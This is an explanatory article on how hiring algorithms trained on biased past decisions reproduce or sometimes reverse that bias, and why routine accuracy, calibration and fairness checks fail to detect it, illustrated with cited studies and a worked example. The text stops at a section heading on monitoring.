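# Self-confirming bias in hiring algorithms: how a model trained on skewed data treats its errors as normal, and how an audit can detect it

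## What a hiring model learns from and when it counts as working

A hiring algorithm is software that scores, ranks or filters job applicants. Many are statistical models, which means another program derives their rules from records of earlier applicants or employees. If the recruiters behind those records favoured one group, the model can learn the same preference, and the employer may never notice because it checks the model against records from the same recruiters. This is self-confirming bias, in which the model's errors look correct in the data used to train, test and monitor it.

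Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* divides hiring into four stages: sourcing (attracting candidates), screening, interviewing and selection. Models are used mostly for screening, and a person usually still makes the final choice. But screening eliminates most applicants. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) describes a Fortune 500 company that receives about 200 applications per opening for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Its recruiters reject 95% of applicants on the résumé alone, and 90% of interviews do not lead to a hire. Each opening therefore results in about ten interviews and one hire, and nearly all the rejections happen before anyone at the company has met the applicant.

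People did the screening at that company. It is uncertain how many employers leave it to a trained model. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which 94% of American, British and German employers used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates, but that figure includes simple keyword filters. They also cite a 2020 survey in which 41% of firms used algorithms to predict how well a worker would fit.

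### Building a screening model

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two programs that the word "algorithm" covers. The screener takes in facts about an applicant and returns a prediction, and the trainer produces the screener from past cases.

The past cases are arranged like a spreadsheet, with one row per person. Most columns hold features, the facts available at the time of application, such as degrees, previous jobs or words on the résumé. One column holds the label, the recorded outcome that the model will predict. The label may be a decision ("hired") or a later measurement (a sales figure, a performance rating). People choose the rows, the features and the label. The trainer then looks for the combination of features that best predicts the label and gives each feature a weight. Kleinberg and colleagues use police recruits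 as an example. If left-handed and right-handed officers have done equally well in the past, the trainer gives handedness no weight. If officers with a college degree have done much better, the degree is likely to end up in the screener, even if no one has a theory of why it matters.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses records from the hiring software vendor pymetrics. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games, and the software turned their play into features. For each client, pymetrics trained a model using at least 50 of the employer's current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative ones. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1, where a score above 0.5 meant "recommend" and a score below it meant "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications fell below the threshold.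 The employer then decided whom to interview, but a position drew 2,404 applications on average, and the paper treats "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection. The label in this design amounts to playing like the current employees the employer picked, which is not a direct measure of how well someone would do the job.

Some newer tools use general-purpose language models that don't learn from the employer's records. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares such models with a production hiring model on real résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen language models as résumé screeners. It found that only GPT-3.5-turbo, by then an old model, significantly favoured men, and that the largest gap, 5.8 percentage points, favoured women. The employer's hiring history can't explain these gaps, because the models weren't trained on it.

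### The test a model has to pass

*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) contrasts software that allocates welfare benefits with software that screens résumés. The benefits software applies an existing rule, so an official can compare its output with the written policy. Résumé-screening software develops the rule itself, so there is no policy to compare it with, and its output is usually compared with more past data instead.

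The builders therefore set aside some of the records before training. The model is not trained on this held-out test set, so it cannot do well on it by memorising particular people. The builders run the screener on the held-out applicants and compare its predictions with the applicants' labels.

Suppose the held-out set contains 100 past applicants, of whom recruiters hired 20. The model recommends 25 people, including 15 of the 20 who were hired. Its accuracy, the share of applicants for whom its output matches the recruiters' decision, is 85%, because it recommends 15 people who were hired and does not recommend 70 who were not. Its true positive rate, the share of hired people it recommends, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its false positive rate, the share of people not hired whom it recommends, is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. Its selection rate, the share of all applicants it recommends, is 25%.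 Auditors usually calculate the selection rate separately for each group, such as men and women.

All these figures change with the threshold, but the AUC ("area under the curve") does not. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. One of the models that Li and colleagues built, which predicts whether an interviewed applicant will be hired, reached 0.64. Given one interviewee whom the firm hired and one whom it did not, the model scored the hired one higher 64% of the time.

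A model is well calibrated if its scores are accurate as probabilities. For example, about 70% of the applicants it gives a score of 0.7 have the positive label.

An analyst can calculate the selection rate without knowing anyone's label. A model scores better on every other measure on this list when it agrees with the label, whether or not the label is right. The word "error" therefore has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A recorded error is a disagreement between the model and the label, while a true error is a disagreement between the model and what the applicant could actually do. If a model rejects a woman who would have done the job well, it makes a true error, but the decision counts as correct in the test if past recruiters also rejected her.

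### Amazon's abandoned résumé tool

The best-known case of a hiring model learning a preference from old records rests on one Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). Dastin reported that Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to rate job candidates from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for particular job functions and locations, covering some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models were trained on ten years of résumés sent to Amazon, most of them from men.

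By 2015 Amazon had realised that its ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed. Verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", raised the score. Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the particular terms it had found, but this did not guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. By the start of 2017 it had disbanded the team.

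Little is publicly known about the tool, and most of that comes from five people who spoke to Dastin anonymously. Amazon declined to comment on the technology's problems. The report gives no error rates or size for the penalty, and it does not identify the label. The models may have predicted who was hired, or they may have rewarded résumés that looked like the ones already on file. It is also unclear whether recruiters used the tool. Amazon said they never used it to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

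Later accounts disagree about whether Amazon used the tool. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* says the company "abandoned its use of the tool", while Brookings describes it as "supposedly built—but never used". Li and colleagues' paper, which cites the same Reuters story, mentions a women's crew team instead of the chess club.

Amazon's tool is also an imperfect example because it had faults besides bias. The same sources told Dastin that problems in the underlying data often led it to recommend unqualified people, and that its results came out "almost at random". Such poor results gave Amazon plenty of reasons to distrust the tool, and its staff did notice the bias. A model would be more troubling if it predicted its label very well and gave nobody a reason to check it.

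### Self-confirming bias

The idea has a forerunner in research on how organisations learn. Park and Puranam (2020), in *Learning what they think vs. learning what they do*, write of "self-confirming biased beliefs", inaccurate beliefs that last because acting on them prevents anyone from finding out that they are false. Their illustration is a manager who hires repeatedly from several types of candidate without knowing at the start how good each type is. After each hire, the manager revises the estimate for that type:

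new estimate = old estimate + φ × (observed performance − old estimate)

Here φ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. Estimates for types the manager did not hire do not change.

In an example with φ = 0.5 and no chance variation, two types are both worth 0.6, but the manager rates one at 0.9 and the other at 0.2. Hiring from the type rated 0.9 corrects the overestimate, lowering it to 0.75, then to 0.675, and so on towards 0.6. The manager hires no one from the type rated 0.2, so that underestimate isn't corrected. Managers in Park and Puranam's model occasionally try a type they rate poorly, so the mistake need not be permanent, but it tends to last longer the less they experiment.

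Park and Puranam note that one of the learners could be a hiring algorithm. A model that predicts "hired" faces a further difficulty that their managers do not. The managers learn from how their hires perform, but the model learns from past decisions, which don't distinguish wrongly rejected applicants from rightly rejected ones. Besides lacking evidence of how rejected applicants would have performed, the model may therefore have training data that supports the mistaken rejections.

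This differs from a self-fulfilling prophecy, though people sometimes call it one, because in a self-fulfilling prophecy the prediction brings about the outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical medical example. A hospital reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. These patients then die sooner than they would have with treatment, as the model predicted, and its AUC stays the same or even improves. The prediction in this example changes what happens to the patient, whereas rejecting a job applicant doesn't change her ability and only makes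 the record wrong.

Self-confirming bias is also not a malfunction, meaning a departure from the design such as a bug that scrambles the scores. A malfunction normally produces a mismatch that someone sees, but not always. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* describes two imaginary police captains who receive crime forecasts that a bug has made essentially random. One sends extra patrols to the predicted hotspots, where they record more crime, so the forecasts look sound. The other rotates officers without changing how heavily they patrol any area, sees that the forecasts do not match the crime figures, and has a reason to investigate. The paper calls the first captain's predicament "errors without error signals", a phrase that also fits a biased hiring model well. However, an engineer who inspected the hiring model would find no such bug, only code that reproduces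 its label, as its designers intended.

The bias can arise without anyone intending it. Kleinberg and colleagues describe deliberate routes, such as a firm constructing its training data so that minority workers appear to have a bad track record. But they suggest that perhaps the most important inadvertent route is a label that is itself a human judgment, such as whom the firm hired in the past. The original recruiters may or may not have discriminated on purpose, and the model can be biased even if the people who build and run it act in good faith.

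Random error differs from a steady preference in how it responds to more data. If recruiters occasionally misjudged men and women by chance, their mistakes would follow no pattern. The mistakes would show up in testing as disagreements between model and label, and with enough records the trainer would average them out. If the recruiters had a steady preference, ten times as many of their records would only let the trainer estimate that preference more precisely.

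### An example with 2,000 applicants

A hypothetical employer has records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who applied for one job. The two groups are equally able. In each, 200 people are strong, 200 are adequate and 600 could not do the work. The recruiters hired every strong or adequate man, but only the strong women.

| Applicants | Number | Hired by past recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Strong men | 200 | 200 |
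| Adequate men | 200 | 200 |
| Men unable to do the job | 600 | 0 |
| Strong women | 200 | 200 |
| Adequate women | 200 | 0 |
| Women unable to do the job | 600 | 0 |

The recruiters selected 40% of the men and 20% of the women. They made 200 true errors, all of them rejections of adequate women.

A vendor now trains a model on these records using two features. One is an ability score that correctly classifies every applicant as strong, adequate or unable. The other is a résumé entry that reveals the applicant's sex, such as membership of a women's society to which every woman in the example belongs. A feature that reveals group membership without naming it is called a proxy. The model learns to predict the label "hired". The held-out records come from the same recruiters and show the same proportions.

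Real data are never this tidy, because ability scores are noisy, recruiters are inconsistent, and two groups of applicants seldom match so closely. The simplification rules out the explanations that the women were weaker or that the model lacked the information to recognise a capable applicant. The 200 adequate women score as high on ability as the 200 adequate men, but they are labelled the same as the 600 women who could not do the job, and the model is trained to predict the label.

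## How past discrimination enters the training data

An auditor can begin by checking what the label column in a vendor's training file records and which applicants have a label. The answers largely determine whether a model will repeat past discrimination or, in some circumstances, do the opposite.

A company can train a hiring model to predict any of several labels in a candidate's record, such as whether the firm called, interviewed, hired, kept or promoted them. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 research datasets whose labels included callbacks, job offers, similarity to current employees, length of service and performance ratings, and found no established practice for choosing between them. The label often comes from the client. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined the websites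 of 18 vendors of screening assessments and found that eight built at least some of their models from the client employer's own data.

### Past decisions as labels

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a program that a British medical school developed in the 1980s to help sort applications, which far outnumbered its places. The program learned from the admission files of earlier years, when the people choosing students had apparently been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and it reproduced their preferences. The British Medical Journal commented that the program was "merely reflecting" a bias "already in the system".

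The hypothetical employer's model does the same. Training produces a screener that requires applicants with the women's society entry to be "strong" but those without it only to be "adequate". It recommends 400 men and 200 women, as the recruiters did.

The trainer has a purely statistical reason to use the society entry. A model given only the ability score could not tell the adequate men from the adequate women, so its predictions would mismatch at least 200 of the 2,000 labels. Adding the society entry removes all 200 mismatches.

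Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, give a mathematical description of labels like these. They suppose that each person has a true probability of deserving the favourable label, and that whoever assigns the labels is trying to be accurate but is biased. The recorded labels are then as close to the truth as a given amount of bias allows. If an unbiased process would select both groups at the same rate, it follows that

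recorded odds = true odds × a constant for the person's group

where the odds are the probability of the favourable label divided by the probability of the unfavourable one. Suppose the constant for women is 1/4. A woman with a true probability of 0.95 has odds of 19, which fall to 4.75, so her recorded probability is 0.83. A woman with a true probability of 0.5 has odds of 1, which fall to 0.25, so hers is 0.2. The borderline candidate loses far more than the outstanding one. The running example is an extreme version of this, since the strong women lose nothing and the adequate women lose everything. But the formula rests on an assumption about how recruiters behave, and a recruiter who objected to outstanding women in particular would break it.

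*Study of the influence of a biased database* (2025) simulated recruitment and trained the main classification methods on either perfect or biased records. The methods' predictions deteriorated as soon as the records were biased.

### Deleting the sex column

Deleting the applicants' sex from the hypothetical employer's file would change nothing, because the model relies on the society entry.

Real applications contain many weaker clues. Fabris and colleagues mention names and languages on a résumé, and voice and appearance in a video interview. Kleinberg and colleagues note that in the United States both neighbourhood and high school can be closely correlated with race, so a model that omits race may still use a stand-in for it.

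Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured how much bias in past evaluations passes into a model's rankings. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, each scored from 4 to 20 by admissions officers. They treated these as the true scores, then added bias by raising men's scores by an average of b points and lowering women's by the same amount. They trained models on the biased scores using text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a document. They left gender out of the features, but a model could still predict it from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.996. As b rose to 2.5, the share of women among the top-ranked fifth of applicants fell to almost zero. The average true score of that fifth also fell, because less qualified men replaced more qualified women.

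The researchers also worked out how much of the penalty a model should absorb. Take one application and write two versions, one with a male name, pronouns and other cues and one with female ones. On average, the gap between the model's scores for the two versions is

score gap = gap with uncorrupted labels + 2b × shift in the estimated probability that the applicant is male

Here 2b is the size of the penalty in the labels, and the shift is the fraction of it that reaches the model's scores. If the features contained no information about gender, the shift would be 0 and the penalty would have no effect on the gap. The shift was 0.91, and with uncorrupted labels the gap was 0.64 points in women's favour, so at b = 1 the formula gives a gap of about 1.2 points in men's favour.

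After the researchers redacted names, pronouns and similar cues, a model could still predict gender with an AUC of 0.813. They got better results by drawing up 396 relevant criteria with the admissions staff and having a language model score every application on them. These features predicted gender with an AUC of only 0.617, and models trained on them had almost no score gap. However, the criteria included degree subjects. When the researchers corrupted the labels to reward applicants from economics, business and engineering, who were mostly men, the quality of the admitted class still declined. These results come from one set of university applications and an artificial bias, so the figures may not carry over to hiring.

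A penalty on a proxy does not prove that the labels were biased. Isley and colleagues' models slightly favoured women even when trained on the uncorrupted scores. They attribute this to the embeddings missing something relevant to admission that was correlated with gender, so the models used gender as a substitute. They suggest that Amazon's penalty on the word "women's" could have the same cause. A model that lacked information about some job-relevant trait more common among the male applicants might mark down "women's" even if its labels were fair. Dastin does not report what label Amazon used, so nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

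### Performance ratings as labels

Training a model to predict job performance instead of recruiters' decisions can still introduce bias, because many measures of performance are also somebody's opinion. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that managers' assessments and customers' ratings bring bias into a model in the same way as past hiring decisions do. According to Fabris and colleagues, stereotypes about competence can lower managers' ratings of women and Black employees. They add that personal relationships with managers can raise ratings, and that employees from minorities may miss out on this benefit if few managers belong to their group.

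A label that involves no one's opinion can still mislead. Length of service, for example, is easy to measure, and employers like to predict it because turnover is expensive. But people who face discrimination or harassment at work tend to leave sooner, and a model trained to favour long service may then mark down applicants who resemble them. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about output. Women in a workplace that is hostile to them may produce less than they would elsewhere. The figures are accurate, but a model trained on them predicts how women do under those conditions, not how they would do if the employer improved the conditions.

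Which group looks better can depend on the measure. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research on financial analysts in which men's earnings forecasts may have been slightly more accurate, but women had better professional reputations. An auditor who suspects that a label favours one group needs an independent measure to check it against.

### Applicants with no outcome

An employer can rate the job performance only of the people it hired, a problem researchers call selective labels. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core of the problem as having to evaluate a new system on data collected under the system it is meant to improve.

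In the running example, 600 people have a performance record and 1,400 do not. The easiest way for the vendor to handle the 1,400 blanks is to fill them with zeros, which treats everyone the employer rejected as someone who failed. If the label is "did the job adequately", all 600 hires get a yes and all 1,400 rejected applicants get a no, including the 200 women who would have done the job adequately. That column is identical to the "hired" column, so the model learns the same two bars as before, even though the vendor can describe it as trained on job performance.

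### Scarcity

People often blame a model's bias on training data that includes too few women or minority applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a firm has hired few women, the model's estimates of how women perform will come from a small sample, so its predictions will be less accurate for women than for men.

Having little data on a group seems to do less damage than wrong labels, though. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the two on seven standard datasets, including data on income, credit and medical images. In one experiment they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In another they kept the group but changed some of its positive labels to negative, as the recruiters in the running example did to half of the women able to do the job. In both, they left the test data unchanged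 and measured the gap between the groups' true positive rates.

Removing the group produced a statistically significant increase in the gap in only two of eight comparisons. The larger increase was in a dataset on income, where the gap between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.21. Changing 20% of the women's positive labels to negative in that dataset had the same effect, and changing all of them raised the gap to 0.55. The damage depended on how well other features served as proxies for the group. In the income data, they predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93. In a dataset on employment, where they predicted race with an AUC of only 0.68, changing every positive label raised the gap from 0.05 to 0.09. None of these datasets contain hiring records, and the "clean" test data may have biases of their own.

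Scarcity can be harmless, as the running example shows. If the vendor deleted all 1,000 women, the model would be trained only on men. It would learn to recommend anyone adequate or strong, and it would give the society entry no weight because no one in the data would have it. Applied to women, it would recommend all 400 who could do the job. Ceccon and colleagues found weak evidence of the same effect. In six of the eight comparisons with 20% of the positive labels changed, leaving the disadvantaged group out entirely gave a smaller gap than including it, although most of the differences were within the noise. Deleting the women works in the example because the ability score means the same thing for men and women. It would fail if the signs of a good applicant differed between them.

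A group's scarcity in the training data is more dangerous when it affects only the positive examples. This can happen when a vendor compares current employees with a wider pool, as in the design Bommasani and colleagues describe. If women make up a third of the employees and half of the pool, any feature that reveals sex helps to distinguish employees from the pool, and training can lead the model to score women lower.

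### When bias reverses

The saying "bias in, bias out" has held up fairly well so far, but Rambachan and Roth (2020) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that the opposite can also happen. Under certain conditions, the more biased a manager has been against a group, the more the resulting model favours that group. They call this bias reversal.

Suppose the vendor in the running example does not have the ability score, because the recruiters could judge ability, perhaps in an interview, but did not record it. The vendor leaves out the rejected applicants and trains the model to predict "strong performer" among the 600 people hired. All 200 of the hired women are strong, compared with 200 of the 400 hired men. The only feature left is the society entry, so the model gives every woman a score of 100% and every man 50%. The recruiters' bias against women therefore makes the model favour women, although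 the two groups of applicants are identical.

The table compares this model with two others that also see only the society entry. The percentages are the scores each model gives.

| Label | Records used | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | All 2,000 applicants | 40% | 20% |
| Did the job adequately, with rejected applicants coded as failures | All 2,000 applicants | 40% | 20% |
| Strong performer | The 600 people hired | 50% | 100% |

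If the recruiters had held women to the standard they used for men, women's scores would have matched men's in every row. The recruiters' bias lowered women's scores from 40% to 20% in the first two rows and raised them from 50% to 100% in the last.

Rambachan and Roth prove the general result with a model of a manager who wants productive workers but demands more of one group. The manager sees everything in the applicant's file and also some things that never reach the data, such as how an interview went. From all this the manager forms an expectation of the applicant's performance, and hires

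- a man if his expected performance is at least c,
- a woman if her expected performance is at least c + τ.

The number τ measures the bias. (Rambachan and Roth's own example is a manager biased against African American applicants.) Women whose files are identical still differ in what the manager learned about them outside the file, so only some of them meet the manager's standard.

A model trained on the manager's hiring decisions predicts what share of these women the manager hires. If the bar they must clear, τ, goes up, fewer of them are hired and the prediction goes down, so the model reproduces the manager's bias. The same happens if the vendor codes rejected applicants as failures, because each additional woman the manager rejects is recorded as a zero even though she might have succeeded in the job.

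A model trained on performance among those hired predicts something else:

predicted performance = average for everyone with that file + average hidden advantage of those hired

The hidden advantage is how much better the manager expected someone to be than their file alone would suggest. When τ goes up, women who had only just cleared the bar no longer do. Those who still clear it have a larger hidden advantage on average, so the prediction for women goes up, while the prediction for men does not change. The hidden advantage is not in the model's data, so the model attributes its effect to the file and raises its prediction for every later applicant with a similar file.

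Suppose a strong performer is worth 1, an adequate one 0.5 and someone unable to do the job 0. The recruiters' bar was 0.5 for men and 1 for women, so c and τ are both 0.5. Applicants in each group average 0.3. The hired men average 0.75, which is 0.3 plus a hidden advantage of 0.45. The hired women average 1, so their hidden advantage is 0.7.

Reversal means only that women do better under the model than they would have if the manager had been less biased. The model does not necessarily favour women over men, and its predictions can still be wrong. Here both predictions are too high, and the one for women is further from the truth. An employer that set its threshold between the two scores would select all 1,000 women, including the 600 who could not do the job, and reject every strong man.

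*Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares hiring models that reverse a firm's bias with models that pass it on. In its analysis, firms that discriminate little do better on average with a model that reverses the bias, while firms that discriminate heavily do better over time with one that passes it on. This may be because the few people a heavily biased firm hires from the disfavoured group are too unusual to represent the rest of that group.

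Rambachan and Roth illustrated their results with records of police stops in New York from 2008 to 2013. They took stops in which officers had searched someone and created artificial datasets by treating some searches as if they had never happened, varying how biased the remaining searches were against African Americans. They hid the officers' stated reasons for the stop from the models. As the bias increased, a model trained to predict whether a search would find contraband put fewer African Americans in the riskier half. Models trained to predict the decision to search, or trained with unsearched people coded as carrying nothing, put more of them there. The researchers chose which searches to keep using the same kind of threshold rule as in their theory, so the exercise shows that the result holds in messy data but not whether real officers or managers follow such a rule.

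### What reversal requires

Reversal requires a label that records performance, but hiring models often use a decision instead. Rambachan and Roth cite several papers that describe this as common. Li and colleagues' conventional model, which learned from the firm's past interview and hiring decisions, would have selected fewer Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews than the recruiters did. Reversal also requires the vendor to leave rejected applicants out of the training data, since filling in their missing outcomes with zeros brings the bias back.

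The performance measure has to be fair too. Suppose managers at the hypothetical employer mark down half of the strong women they supervise. Then 100 of the 200 hired women (50%) are labelled "strong", the same share as for men. The recruiters' bias and the managers' bias cancel out, and the model treats the two groups alike. If the managers mark down three-quarters of the strong women, 25% of the hired women are labelled "strong" and the model favours men.

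The manager must also have known something that the model does not. If the ability score were restored to the data, a model trained to predict "strong performer" among the hired would use that score and ignore the society entry, because the score predicts the label perfectly. In résumé screening, a model that reads the same résumés as the recruiters has most of the information they had, so any bias at that stage would leave little hidden advantage for the model to misread. If the recruiters never hired women with a certain kind of file, those women have no performance records, and the theorem does not cover them.

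Finally, the model has to be able to tell the groups apart. If it has neither a sex column nor good proxies, the effect can go either way. For example, a type of file may be common among men and rare among women. If a biased manager stops hiring the weaker women with that file, the average performance of hires who have it goes up, and most of the later applicants who benefit are men. Deleting the sex column can therefore undo a reversal that would have helped women. Rambachan and Roth show that their results still hold when the manager makes random mistakes, as long as the mistakes are unrelated to the applicant's real ability and meet a technical condition on their distribution.

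### Which women the manager hires

Kleinberg and colleagues describe a manager who feels threatened by women who are "too competent", so he hires women only if they had below-average interviews. If interview results help predict performance, the women he hires will do worse than other women with the same files. A model will then underestimate women even if it is trained to predict performance and its data includes only the people he hired.

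In both papers, the model's error comes from information that influenced who was hired but is hidden from the model. The papers differ over how that information affects a woman's chances. Rambachan and Roth assume that a manager, however biased, still prefers a better woman to a worse one, while Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the manager prefers the worse one. The direction of the bias depends on this assumption, as three versions of the running example show. In each, the recruiters hire all 400 able men and 200 of the 400 able women, and ability is not among the model's inputs.

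| Women the recruiters hired | Hired women who are strong | Hired men who are strong | Model trained on "strong" among those hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 strong women | 100% | 50% | Favours women |
| 200 drawn by lot from the 400 able women | About 50% | 50% | Treats them about equally |
| The 200 adequate women | 0% | 50% | Favours men |

Rambachan and Roth's assumption seems more natural for an employer that cares about results, since the manager in the last row turns away his best applicants. But neither paper measures how often real managers behave in each way. Hiring counts can't show how managers at a particular firm behave either, because the recruiters select 40% of the men and 20% of the women in all three rows.

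## Why routine checks find nothing wrong

Before handing over the model in the running example, the vendor tests it on the held-out records. The model recommends everyone the recruiters hired and nobody else, so its accuracy is 100%. For both men and women, its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0%.

Measured against the applicants' actual ability, the same model is 90% accurate. It makes 200 errors for every 2,000 applicants, all of them rejections of women who could do the job. It accepts every man who could do the job but only half of the women who could.

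Suppose another vendor offers an unbiased model, which recommends all 400 able men and all 400 able women. The employer tests it on the same records. The recruiters rejected 200 of the women it recommends, so its accuracy is only 90%. Those 200 are a quarter of the 800 women the recruiters rejected, so the model's false positive rate is 25% for women and 0% for men.

| | Biased model | Unbiased model |
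|---|---|---|
| Applicants recommended | 400 men, 200 women | 400 men, 400 women |
| Accuracy against the records | 100% | 90% |
| False positive rate for women, against the records | 0% | 25% |
| Accuracy against true ability | 90% | 100% |
| Able women recommended | 50% | 100% |

An employer that relied on the test would buy the biased model and might suspect the other one of favouring women. The selection rates differ, at 40% for men and 20% for women, but an employer that saw a perfect test score could easily conclude that the men were better applicants.

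### Held-out testing

Testing a model on held-out data catches memorisation. But a random split puts the recruiters' preference into both the training data and the test data, so a model that has learned the preference does equally well on both. Ceccon and colleagues warn that biased labels are at high risk of going undetected for this reason.

The test also influences which model gets built, because vendors commonly train several versions and keep the one with the best score. A version that ignores the society entry fails to match at least 200 labels and scores 90% at best, so it scores lower than the version that uses the entry. An engineer who cares only about accuracy will therefore pick the version that uses the proxy, even if they have never thought about sex.

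Employers that use a general-purpose language model also need something to check it against. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, note that earlier work judged accuracy by how well a model's choices matched human ratings or past hires. They consider this a poor baseline because the humans may have been wrong or biased. A model with no preference between men and women would score lower if it were compared with recruiters who had one. Castleman and colleagues instead generated pairs of résumés in which one candidate has all of the other's relevant qualifications and some extra ones. The right answer then doesn't depend on any recruiter, but the method works only for clear-cut pairs.

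### Calibration

A calibration check also relies on the labels. The model that predicted "hired" from the society entry alone gave every man a score of 40% and every woman 20%, the same shares the recruiters hired. It is therefore perfectly calibrated, overall and within each sex. But 40% of the women could do the job. If an analyst raised the women's scores to 40%, the check would show that the model overestimated women.

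*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper by a team at Facebook, describes a real case of this kind from health care. An algorithm predicted patients' medical costs, and its users treated the prediction as a measure of each patient's need for care. Black patients tended to incur lower costs than equally ill white patients, so a cost prediction can be accurate for Black patients and still understate their need. A calibration check can reveal the problem only if it compares the scores with a measure of health.

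### Error rates by group

Many fairness reports compare a model's error rates between groups. Equal opportunity, a common standard, requires equal true positive rates. Equalised odds, a stricter standard, also requires equal false positive rates. Both are normally applied to recorded errors, so the biased model in the running example meets both, while the unbiased model fails equalised odds.

In a paper summarised by HeiCAD, an AI and data science centre in Düsseldorf, Mittelstadt calls such measures "bias-preserving". A model that predicts its labels perfectly always satisfies these measures, however biased the labels are. Bakalar and colleagues observed that papers on these measures commonly acknowledge that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias.

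Enforcing such a standard can make a good model worse. To give the unbiased model equal false positive rates, the vendor could stop recommending the 200 adequate women. It could also keep them and recommend 150 of the 600 men who can't do the job, which would raise the men's rate to 25% too. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Blum and Stangl that, under biased labels, several fairness criteria fail to correct the bias and can worsen performance for most groups.

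Real models never match their labels perfectly, however, and then these measures can react to biased labels. Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, tested how well six measures did so. Their data covered about 130,000 Americans, each with a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they were to sign up for a state agency's services. They treated a score of 0.5 or more as a true positive, then added two kinds of bias:

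- For label bias, they marked white people as positive from a score of 0.3 and Black people only from 0.7.
- For sampling bias, they kept 80% of the white people with high scores but only 20% of those with low scores, and kept every Black person.

They trained models on data with neither bias, one of them or both, and computed the measures on test data with the same bias.

One experiment used only white people's records and assigned race at random, so the two groups were truly alike. Most measures reacted about equally to label bias and sampling bias, but the gap in false positive rates was more sensitive to sampling bias, and the gap in average residuals (the prediction minus the label) was more sensitive to label bias.

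In the other experiment they kept the original groups, in which 12% of Black people and 54% of white people were true positives. All six measures showed a substantial disparity before the researchers added any bias, and most barely changed when they added label bias. An auditor would see only one dataset, with no unbiased version to compare it with. Hinnefeld and colleagues concluded that detecting label bias is "extremely challenging" when the true rates differ. An auditor of a hiring model therefore can't interpret a gap in error rates without some idea of how able the two groups really are, which past decisions don't provide.

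Random label errors can also distort measured disparities. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) kept a model fixed and flipped up to 30% of the labels in its test data. In an income prediction task, flipping 10% changed the measured calibration error by at least 20%. The smallest group's figures changed more than the largest group's in every dataset. When they flipped training labels instead, even 5% could significantly change the results for smaller groups. The flips were random, whereas a biased recruiter consistently favours one group, so the experiment does not show how discrimination distorts an audit. But it does mean that a modest disparity affecting a small group may come from careless record-keeping.

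### Searching for mislabelled records

Some tools look for wrong labels directly. They train a model on part of the data, use it to predict labels for the rest, and list the records with labels to which the model assigns a very low probability. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) adapted one such method, confident learning, to images in which annotators outlined objects such as skin lesions. They counted the pixels where a confident prediction contradicted the annotation and compared the counts between groups. The method requires no verified labels, but they caution that without them the counts are only proxy estimates and may reflect the model's own systematic errors.

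Suppose the vendor in the running example lists every record whose label has a predicted probability below 10%. The adequate women are a tenth of the file and all have the same label, so the model predicts their rejections with near certainty and the list includes none of them. Removing the society entry doesn't help. The model then gives each of the 400 adequate applicants a 50% chance of being hired, because the recruiters hired half of them, so the women's rejections are still well above the 10% cutoff.

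The list can even pick out the wrong people. Suppose one fair-minded recruiter had hired 10 of the 200 adequate women. The model would then give each adequate woman a 5% chance of being hired, and the list would consist of those 10 women, whose labels are the only correct ones among the 200. A vendor that "cleaned" its data by changing those 10 labels to "not hired" would remove the last evidence that contradicts the bias.

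*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* describes a method that starts from a model's wrong predictions on test data and works back to the training records that contributed most to them. The researchers tried it on handwritten digits and chest X-rays after flipping some labels themselves. The method needs wrong predictions, and the hypothetical vendor's test does not produce any.

### Monitoring a model in use

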